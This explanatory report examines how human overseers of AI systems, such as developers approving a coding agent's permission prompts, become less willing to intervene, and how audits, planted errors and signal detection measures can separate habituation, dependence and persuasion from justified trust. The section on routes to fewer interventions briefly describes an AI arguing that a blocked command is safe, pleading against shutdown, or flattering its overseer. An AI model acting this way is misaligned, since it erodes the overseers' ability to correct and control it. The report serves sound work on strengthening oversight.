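# Detecting gradual erosion of overseers' willingness to intervene on AI systems

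## What it means for an overseer to become less willing to intervene

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Governments and companies rely on it as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The safeguard can weaken even when the rules and the staff stay the same. Over weeks or months, overseers may stop fewer of the system's actions because their attention has faded, they can no longer easily do without the system, or its output has persuaded them. They may also have good reason to stop fewer actions if the system now makes fewer mistakes. Research on the erosion of oversight tries to measure the decline and distinguish between these explanations.

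A familiar example is a developer using an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes code, runs commands and edits files on the developer's computer. Before many of these actions, the agent displays a permission prompt asking the developer to approve the action. Suppose the developer reads the first ten prompts of the day carefully and rejects one because the command would have changed a folder outside the project. The developer then approves the next two hundred without reading them, most within a second. Nothing bad happens. The reject button still works, and the developer still knows what a dangerous command looks like.

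Real developers describe much the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee described clicking through repeated permission prompts without looking at them closely, and 33.6% of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. Other users turn the prompts off, because leaving them on means answering hundreds per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

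### Overseers and interventions

An overseer is a person who monitors an AI system and has the authority and means to intervene. A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan is an overseer, and so is the developer with the two hundred prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents make the distinction between user and overseer less clear. The developer wants the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe, so every rejection delays their own work.

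Intervention covers rejecting, changing, interrupting, overriding or shutting down what an AI system does. Rejecting one command takes a few seconds. Interrupting an agent mid-task may waste an hour of its work, and shutting down a system that a whole department uses may disrupt far more work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also count slower measures, such as escalating a decision or retraining the system. These may be the job of developers or compliance officers who look at weeks of data at once.

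A person may be willing to intervene in one way but not in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A claim that oversight has eroded therefore has to specify the kind of intervention.

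The easiest figure for organizations to collect is the override rate, the share of an AI system's reviewed outputs or actions that overseers reject or change. This rate is ambiguous on its own, because an overseer who stops five actions in every hundred may have caught five real errors or blocked five harmless commands while the errors went through. Distinguishing these cases requires the error prevalence (the share of the AI's actions that are wrong or harmful), the hit rate (the share of those errors that the overseer stops) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct actions that the overseer stops). Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgments, uses the hit and false-alarm rates to separate sensitivity (d′), how well an overseer tells bad actions from good ones, from criterion (c), how much evidence the overseer requires before stopping an action.

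### Willingness, ability, opportunity and authority

The less evidence of a problem an overseer needs before acting, the more willing they are to intervene. Someone who halts an agent on a vague suspicion is more willing than someone who waits for an error message. More willingness is not always better. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an automated plant where operators would turn off the automatic control at night unless a manager was there to watch them. A decline in willingness therefore counts as erosion only if improvement in the AI does not justify it.

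Willingness is only one of the things an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button removes this power, and so does a workplace that ignores whatever the reviewer reports.
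- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies. A prompt to run a script named setup.py tells the developer almost nothing, because the risky code may sit inside the script.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job. Supervising a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
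- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A person who lacks motivation, or whose interests conflict with the role, fails this condition even with the other three in place.

Ability (noticing a problem and knowing what to do about it) belongs mainly to epistemic access. Opportunity (a working control and time to use it) and authority (permission to use it) both bear on causal power. Willingness belongs mainly to fitting intentions, but only roughly. Sterz and colleagues discuss "learned carelessness", a habit that forms when a reliable system goes a long time without bad consequences, and they allow that it could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. The developer in the example illustrates this. They don't want to let a harmful command through, but because they have stopped reading, they will reject a command only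 if something about it stands out. In practice, they now need much stronger evidence before they act.

Overseers can lack the authority to intervene in practice even when the rules grant it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes an example from Poland. From 2014 to 2019, the country's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under these conditions, a low override rate would reveal little about whether advisers wanted to intervene.

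Authority and willingness also affect each other. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may hold back when they cannot easily explain their doubts, even though they still have the authority to intervene. Conversely, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study built on workshops and work psychology, treats good intentions as something employers can encourage by making the work motivating and satisfying.

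### Three routes to fewer interventions

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal because the signal is repeated. The two hundred prompts are the standard example. Habituation is easy to confuse with learning, because each harmless prompt is also weak evidence that the agent behaves well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI tools, participants found further checking less worthwhile after repeated success, but they also adjusted their effort to the stakes and the time available. One way to distinguish habituation from learning is to test whether overseers still read an unusual or dangerous prompt properly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If they do as they say, their inattention is at least partly selective.

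Overseers are dependent on an AI when doing without it has become hard, through lost skill, workload or attachment. Unlike habituated overseers, they may notice a problem and still not intervene. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* reported that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A developer in that position may see that an agent is taking a poor approach and let it continue, because the alternative is to write the code by hand, slowly and perhaps badly. Similarly, a team that has accepted more projects because the agent is fast may be unable to pause it without missing deadlines. Attachment matters more with chatbots that people use for company.

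Persuasion changes the overseer's judgment through the content of the AI's output. An agent might argue that a blocked command is safe, or a chatbot might plead emotionally against being switched off. Flattery is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. An overseer whose plan the agent has just praised may check less carefully how the agent carries it out. This is an inference, because the cited research found greater trust in the models, not reluctance to stop them.

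### Complacency and bias

Two older terms from research on automation overlap with erosion. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A developer is complacent if they approve an agent's prompt without reading it, when the agent is wrong often enough that they should check. Automation bias is following a machine's output over contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A developer shows automation bias if they read the prompt, see that the action would delete a folder they need, and approve it because they assume the agent has a reason.

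Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Neither term implies a change over time, so a new employee can be complacent on the first morning. Identifying erosion requires comparing how a person or organization behaves now with how the same person or organization behaved before.

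Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983, writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But skills fade without use, and after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training their operators.

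### Timescales and levels

Willingness to intervene can erode within a single session. In a test Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the figures come from different people at different points in a session, not from the same people over time.

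Changes over months can be measured by following the same people. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Over years, the main concern is loss of skill. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

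That last change happens to a workforce, even if no individual in it becomes less willing to intervene. Erosion can therefore occur in a person, a team or an organization. A team may come to regard rejections as a nuisance, so that new members learn to approve quickly. An organization can set targets that penalize careful review. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data with welfare recipients' reported income to identify supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Testing each employee's attentiveness would have missed these targets, which were the main cause of the poor review.

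### Why erosion is hard to see

An approval looks the same in the records whether or not anyone read the request. Requiring overseers to do more does not necessarily help. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described continuing to prompt an AI and approve its actions without reasoning about the content.

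When overseers become less willing to intervene, the change has no visible consequence until the AI makes a serious mistake and no one steps in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can exist long before any failure gets through. A failure can also restore vigilance for a while. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A measurement taken just after an incident may therefore make oversight look better than it usually is.

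Even a clear decline in intervention has several possible explanations. Yu and colleagues consider habituation, growing workload and justified trust, and favor habituation because comments fell as approvals rose. But they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and reviewers would also have less to comment on if it had. Misreading the decline can affect how AI systems are designed and trained. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train AI systems on the responses of people whose oversight has already degraded.

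No single kind of evidence settles the matter. One of the most direct is the planted error, a known fault that testers put before an overseer, without real consequences, to see whether the overseer catches it. Each kind answers a different question:

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What pattern would erosion produce, and what pattern would a reasonable response to better AI produce? | Whether people behave as the model assumes |
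| Laboratory experiments | Does a particular cause, such as high reliability or flattery, make people stop fewer errors? | Whether the effect appears in ordinary work |
| Trials over repeated exposure | Does the same person's response weaken with practice or over days and weeks? | Whether it keeps weakening after the trial ends |
| Records of deployed systems | How do approvals, rejections and interruptions change in real use? | How many of the approved actions were wrong |
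| Self-reports | Do overseers notice a change in themselves, and how do they explain it? | What they actually did |
| Incident reports | Has a failure to intervene contributed to real harm? | How often overseers failed without any harm following |
| Planted errors and shutdown drills | Does this overseer stop a known fault now? | Whether people who suspect a test behave as usual |

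## What a falling override rate can and cannot show

The override rate depends on the AI as well as on the overseer. If p is the error prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, adding the justified stops to the needless ones gives the override rate R:

R = pH + (1 − p)F

A log of approvals and rejections shows the override rate R but none of the three quantities on the right. A drop in any of them can lower R. One of them is the false-alarm rate, which is better when lower, so a falling override rate can mean that oversight is improving.

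The equation limits how much of a fall better AI can explain. If the overseer behaves as before, each percentage-point drop in error prevalence lowers the override rate by H − F points. Because H − F cannot exceed 1, error prevalence must then have fallen by at least as much as the override rate. Among the code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed, the share of reviews that ended without approval fell by 6.7 points. If every withheld approval counts as an intervention, better code can explain the whole fall only if the share of faulty code changes fell by at least 6.7 points. With a more realistic H − F of 0.5, that share would have to fall by more than 13 points. An audit of the code could check whether it did.

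The rate can also change because the work has changed. Suppose a developer rejects 15% of requests to delete files and 1% of requests to read them. If half of the requests are deletions and half are reads, the override rate is 8%. If the agent moves to a project where only a tenth are deletions, the rate drops to 2.4%, even though the developer still rejects the same share of each kind of request. The rate also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas R counts a badly named variable and a deleted database as one error each.

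### Separating ability from willingness

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each depend on both the overseer's sensitivity and their criterion. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from criterion with a simple model. Each action looks suspicious to the overseer to some degree. Wrong actions look more suspicious on average than acceptable ones, but the two groups overlap, and the model describes suspicion in each group as a bell curve of the same width. The overseer stops any action that looks more suspicious than some cutoff, which is their criterion.

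Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. An overseer with a c of zero is as likely to miss an error as to stop a correct action. A positive c means the overseer leans toward approving actions, and a negative c means the overseer leans toward stopping them.

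Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to the oversight of AI. The theory fits Gaube and colleagues' account of error detection, in which the overseer identifies inadequate behavior and then decides whether to override it. On this reading, d′ measures the ability to identify inadequate behavior and c measures willingness to intervene, with a higher c meaning less willingness.

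An experiment with 290 people in the UK shows why both are worth calculating. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others saw AI output that was right 70% of the time, either as a recommendation or through tools for exploring the evidence without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, depending on the design. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same c as those working alone.

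The criterion also fell between the ten training puzzles and the ten test puzzles in two of the three recommendation groups, while sensitivity rose in every group. Someone tracking accuracy alone would have missed the shift. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no more resistant to the recommendations. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but lay participants solving word puzzles are weak evidence for that. Their c also doesn't measure willingness to override an AI, because it concerns the evidence for a theme, not the evidence that the AI is wrong. The finding that applies to oversight is that a person's standard of evidence can shift within about half an hour with no visible change in performance.

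### How much evidence an overseer should want

A higher criterion is sometimes the right response to better AI. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the criterion that yields the best results on average. It uses β, which states how many times likelier the evidence must be if the action is wrong than if it is right. In the terms of oversight, let K be what the overseer loses by stopping a correct action instead of approving it, and L what they lose by approving a wrong action instead of stopping it. The best value is then:

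β* = [(1 − p) / p] × (K / L)

With equal costs and one wrong action in ten, β* is 9. The odds are nine to one that the next action is fine, so only evidence that points the other way at least nine to one should lead the overseer to stop it. If one action in fifty is wrong, β* is 49. The best criterion on the earlier scale follows as c* = ln(β*) / d′. It rises whenever errors become rarer, whatever the costs. (People do miss more errors when errors are rare, an effect well known from experiments on visual search.)

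Erosion can then be defined fairly exactly as the overseer's actual c rising increasingly far above c*. If c rises only as much as c*, the overseer is responding reasonably to better AI.

The value of K/L in the formula depends on whose losses count. A developer who stops an agent loses time on their own task, while a leak of customer data mostly hurts the customers and the company. K/L is therefore larger for the developer than for the company, so a higher criterion suits the developer. A habit of quick approval can be sensible for the developer but unacceptable to the company that relies on them as a safeguard. Before an organization can call a change erosion, it has to say how much harm it thinks a missed error does.

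Some agents run alongside a classifier that flags risky actions. Douer and Meyer show that an overseer should then use separate criteria for flagged and unflagged actions, replacing p with the error prevalence in each group. If 40% of flagged actions and 1% of unflagged actions are wrong, and a needless override is as bad as a missed error, β* is 1.5 for flagged actions and 99 for the rest. An override rate that pools both groups mostly reflects how often the classifier raises a flag.

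The initial override rate may also be too high. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. If new overseers behave like this, some of their early overrides are mistakes, and a decline over the following weeks is partly a correction.

### Five cases with numbers

The table applies this to 1,000 reviewed actions. The overseer starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which gives a d′ of 2.90 and a c of 0.61.

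| Situation | p | H | F | d′ | c | R | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 | 9.8% | 20 |
| AI improves, overseer unchanged | 2% | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 | 3.6% | 4 |
| AI improves, overseer adopts the new best criterion | 2% | 60% | 0.4% | 2.90 | 1.19 | 1.6% | 8 |
| AI unchanged, only the criterion rises | 10% | 35% | 0.05% | 2.90 | 1.83 | 3.6% | 65 |
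| AI unchanged, overseer reads 36% of requests and approves the rest | 10% | 29% | 0.7% | 1.89 | 1.50 | 3.6% | 71 |

Three of these situations produce the same override rate of 3.6%, but the overseer misses 4 errors in one and 65 and 71 in the others. Someone who saw only the fall from 9.8% to 3.6% could not tell whether the number of missed errors had fallen to a fifth or more than tripled.

The row with the new best criterion is based on the assumption that the overseer's original criterion was also the best one, which it would be if a missed error were about one and a half times as bad as a needless stop. When the AI improves, this overseer requires stronger evidence before intervening, and the hit rate drops from 80% to 60%. They miss 8 errors instead of the 4 an unchanged overseer would miss, but they interrupt only about 4 correct actions instead of nearly 20. With that weighting, the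 needless stops avoided outweigh the extra missed errors, so even a falling hit rate does not prove erosion. If a missed error were a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the best criterion would still rise as the AI improved, but only from −0.83 to −0.25, and an overseer using it would stop about 95% of errors.

By the same arithmetic, a c of 1.83 would be hard to defend when a tenth of the actions are wrong. It would be the best choice only if a needless stop were about 22 times as bad as a missed error. With the original relative weights for these two mistakes, it would suit an AI that got about one action in 300 wrong.

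The last row is closest to the developer who clicks through two hundred prompts. This overseer still judges requests as well as ever when they read them, but they read only about a third. Both of their rates therefore shrink by the same proportion, which lowers the calculated d′ and raises c. A manager who mistook the lower d′ for a loss of ability might send the developer on a course about dangerous commands, which wouldn't help with the prompts they never read. Interpreting c as willingness and d′ as ability works only for actions the overseer has looked at. Records of how long each prompt stayed open, or whether the developer expanded its details, can help identify the actions they didn't look at.

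A steady override rate can also mislead. If the criterion rises to 1.83 while the AI gets worse and p climbs to 28%, the override rate stays at 9.8% but missed errors rise from 20 to 180. Or suppose an overseer begins to stop exactly the actions that a classifier flags. Their override rate may look healthy, but human responsibility would be zero by Douer and Meyer's measure, which is the share of uncertainty about the person's choices that remains once the system's classification is known.

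The exact figures assume that suspicion follows bell curves, which real suspicion may not. The false-alarm rate of 0.05% is especially sensitive to this assumption because it comes from the far tail of a curve. The number of missed errors is less sensitive. Overseers cannot catch more errors than the number of actions they stop, so the share of actions that are missed errors is at least p − R, the error prevalence minus the override rate. If 10% of actions are wrong and overseers stop 3.6% of actions, they miss at least 64 errors in every 1,000 actions, whatever the shape of the curves. An override rate below the error prevalence therefore proves that overseers are missing errors, but not that the overseers have changed.

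### Is complacency a real state?

When an override rate falls, people often say that the overseer has become complacent. Researchers have disagreed for more than two decades about whether complacency explains anything.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have checked. A person with several displays cannot watch them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. A missed fault therefore does not by itself prove complacency. They wrote that to call behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the problem may lie in the system's design (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

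The logic is sound, and the table supports it, since even the overseer with the best possible criterion misses 40% of the errors. But it is hard to apply in practice, because the ideal checking rate depends on how common errors are, and overseers learn that only from experience. Two hundred harmless prompts in a row are compatible with a true error prevalence of up to about 1.5%. The record is even weaker evidence if the developer approved those prompts without reading them, because they know only about errors that later caused visible trouble. An overseer's checking rate can therefore be reasonable given everything they have seen and still be too low.

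*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* put the proposal into practice. It assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, calculated which way had the lowest penalty, and compared earlier experimental data with that optimum. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as one would expect if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, and the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor monitoring. The improvement is evidence mainly against the idea that complacency builds up with exposure. If complacency just means checking less than the automation's reliability warrants, people could be complacent from the start and gradually become less so.

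Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), using complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion presented as science. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that nothing can falsify these models, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

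The charge about labels is fair when the only evidence that a reviewer was complacent is the missed error that complacency is supposed to explain. *The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later paper in the dispute, makes this objection of circularity to the model linking complacency to attention that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in their 2010 review. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring checking separately from its results. If one group of reviewers opens fewer files than another and also misses more errors, the difference in checking is a finding, because the two groups could have opened the same number of files.

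That contribution also warns that a precise definition can be internally consistent without representing anything in the world. The warning applies to d′ and c as much as to complacency. The formulas return a value of c for any pair of rates between 0% and 100%, including those of the developer who skipped two prompts out of three, but that developer's c does not describe a standard of evidence that anyone applied.

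Complacency can be modeled specifically enough to test, so the charge that nothing can falsify it is too strong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) described a computer model, based on neural network principles, that reproduced several experimental results, including the basic complacency effect, the effects of varying reliability and task complexity, and the effects of periodically returning manual control to operators. However, explaining known results is an easier test than predicting new ones, and the model might support a pattern in behavior without showing that a mental state underlies it.

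Examples of overuse of the term "complacency" are easy to find. Aerossurance notes that a widely used scheme for classifying human error lists complacency without defining it. In an analysis going back to 2005, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch coded "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents to track workers that it examined. In one near miss, close to Bessacarr in May 2015, a team had walked back from the site with trains running and come to no harm, so they did it again after lunch. Everyone on the team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the word seems to add little to the description of what they did.

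In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested asking instead whether people had failed to perceive a risk or had perceived it and accepted it. This distinction is useful for overseers of AI because it matches the two parts of the formula for β*. Someone who underestimates the risk has too low a p, and better information about errors may help. Someone who accepts the risk has too high a K/L, perhaps because every rejection takes them an hour, in which case their workload or incentives have to change.

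Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics in 2008, arguing that a large body of research supports three of the disputed ideas: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. Researchers can measure each of these through behavior, bodily signals and people's own reports, and each is distinct from performance on the task. That answers the charge of circularity for those three ideas. But they did not defend complacency by name, so the critics' original example is partly unanswered. Trust ratings can't stand in for a measure of complacency, because people can trust a system a great deal and still check it as often as they should.

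Erosion can be measured without settling the dispute between Dekker and Hollnagel and Moray and Inagaki. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance, and Moray and Inagaki wanted a standard to compare performance with. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and an ideal criterion provide both. A more recent objection would still apply. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticize the widespread view of people as components of work systems, and signal detection theory does treat the overseer as a detector with two settings. Real overseers also do other things, such as learning to write clearer instructions. A developer who does this prevents errors, but the effort appears in the records only as a lower override rate.

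### Data that separate the explanations

An audit of approved actions is the most direct way to tell better AI from worse oversight. An independent auditor checks a random sample of the actions the overseer approved and calculates what share were wrong. In the table's second row, where only the AI improved, 0.4% of approved actions are wrong, compared with 6.7% where the criterion rose instead. A sample of 300 would contain about one error in the first case and about 20 in the second.

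Auditing only the rejections would make the overseer whose criterion rose look better than the one who did not change. Where the criterion rose, 99% of rejections are correct, because this overseer acts only when the problem is obvious, but they also miss 65 errors. Where the AI improved and the overseer did not change, 45% of rejections are correct. If auditors sample both approvals and rejections, they can work out p, H and F, and from those the whole table. They can also tell a raised criterion from skipped reading, because the overseer who skips most prompts still rejects some harmless actions among those they read.

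Audits work only if the auditors can recognize errors, and they are poor at detecting rare ones. If auditors examine 3,000 approved actions and find none harmful, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 approved actions are harmful. That is little reassurance when a single action could wipe a company's records.

Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, but testers can plant fifty in a month when the AI would have produced none, and they know the right answer to each. With fifty requests, a hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is enough to distinguish it from 35%. Interpreting a hit rate also requires a false-alarm rate. On its own, the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would fit either a criterion 0.69 higher (more reluctance to intervene) or a sensitivity 1.38 lower (less ability to tell dangerous requests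 from safe ones). Ordinary work supplies plenty of correct actions for estimating false alarms, if someone has confirmed they were correct.

Both planted and real errors can also become harder or easier to detect from one test to the next. As an AI improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes and make only subtle ones, so d′ falls even though the overseer is as good as before. With fixed reference cases, overseers judge the same actions, or closely matched ones, every few months, so a change in their answers cannot come from a change in the AI.

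Educational testers face a similar problem with examiners who grow more lenient. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that estimates each candidate's ability, each question's difficulty and each examiner's severity on a single scale. It notes that severity can drift and needs monitoring. In oversight, the AI corresponds to the candidate and the overseer to the examiner, so erosion would appear as falling severity on material of known difficulty. The paper also points to a weakness of reference cases, because a question that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. Test designers therefore write variants that change the surface details but keep whatever makes the question hard. In oversight, a dangerous command could reappear with a different folder and stated purpose.

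Reference cases do not show what the best criterion is. If the AI has truly improved, a sensible overseer might let more of the borderline cases through, as in the table's third row. An organization therefore needs the audit to estimate p, the planted errors and reference cases to estimate how the overseer behaves, and its own view of how bad each kind of mistake is to judge whether that behavior suits p. All of this takes substantial resources. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe regulators as choosing between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that consume a lot of resources. An override rate is worth collecting because it takes nearly as little effort as a checklist, but by itself it can justify little more than a closer look.

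### Shutting down a whole system

Shutdowns, the most drastic intervention, are often too rare to give a useful rate. A developer may answer hundreds of permission prompts in a week, but a hospital or a bank might shut down an AI system once a year, or never. If a department has averaged one shutdown a year, it has a 37% chance of going a full year without one even if nobody's willingness has changed. It would take three years without a shutdown before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by then the department would probably have a different system and some different staff.

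Frequent small interventions, such as rejecting commands, are poor evidence of whether overseers would shut a system down. A needless shutdown has far worse consequences than a needlessly rejected command, so K is larger and a stricter criterion may be right. People who readily reject commands might still hesitate over a shutdown, and their daily record would not show it. Evidence about shutdown has to come from drills or from the few occasions when someone had good reason to shut the system down.

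## Experiments on monitoring automation and on repeated exposure

In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the automation fails, so they know exactly how often it fails and can count every failure that people miss. This is rarely possible with the records of a working system. Many of the experiments come from aviation and process control research that predates current AI, and most last only a few hours.

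### Watching a machine while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 people.

Each participant did three tasks at once in four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a target centered and moved fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady. The third task, which a computer mostly handled, was to watch four gauges for pointers that drifted off center. Sixteen of these faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had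 ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that catching its misses was their job.

For half of the people, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. People with the alternating automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while detection stayed low among people with constant automation. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they practiced without automation. The constant-automation group did no better on the joystick or fuel tasks, so it was not sacrificing fault detection to improve on those tasks.

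The number of failures cannot explain the gap. The alternating automation missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, more than the better constant automation (2) and fewer than the worse one (7), yet the people supervising it did better than both constant groups. Detection also did not differ significantly between the two constant groups, although a sensible overseer would watch a machine that misses 7 faults in 16 more closely than one that misses 2. That comparison is weak, because if the groups were equal in size, the six people with the better automation faced only 12 missed faults in total per block. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the main result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device does not change.

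The gap widened mostly because people with alternating automation improved. The constant group detected failures poorly from early on until the automation broke down completely near the end. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can check a machine too little, but not that they check it less over time. It is also little help in judging how much evidence people wanted before acting, because pressing the key had no downside for them and the 1992 report gives no false-alarm rates.

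In the other 1993 experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was very efficient, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference. Competing work seems to be a condition for this kind of complacency, and a developer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else meets that condition. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

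### After the first failure

For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the experimenters switched off the automated fault detection without telling anyone. People who had worked with constant automation then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

A single early failure can have a more lasting effect. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, which each stayed visible for ten seconds.

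In the second of two experiments, 88 students worked with the aid. Half saw it fail once at the start. Within each half, some then received 5 correct diagnoses in a row and others received 20, before the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

| Earlier failure? | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
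| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one failure reduced the error rate by about three quarters. A longer run of good advice made no significant difference, and among students who had never seen a failure, the raw error rate was lower after the longer run. This counts against the idea that every correct answer makes people a little more careless, although 11 errors in total are too few to rule out a modest effect.

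Students who saw the early failure trusted the aid much less at first. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid worked properly, but their checking did not decline. They opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure, and the difference lasted throughout the session.

Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. Another 4 had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, as if they had looked without taking it in. Only 1 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. That student is the only clear case of someone noticing the problem but being unwilling to intervene. The other 10 errors were failures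 of attention, and a reviewer could have detected only 6 of them from a log of opened readings.

Less checking can also be an improvement. In the first experiment, with 56 students, those working with an aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but continued to open more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning to check efficiently, although someone who counted only total readings opened would have called it erosion.

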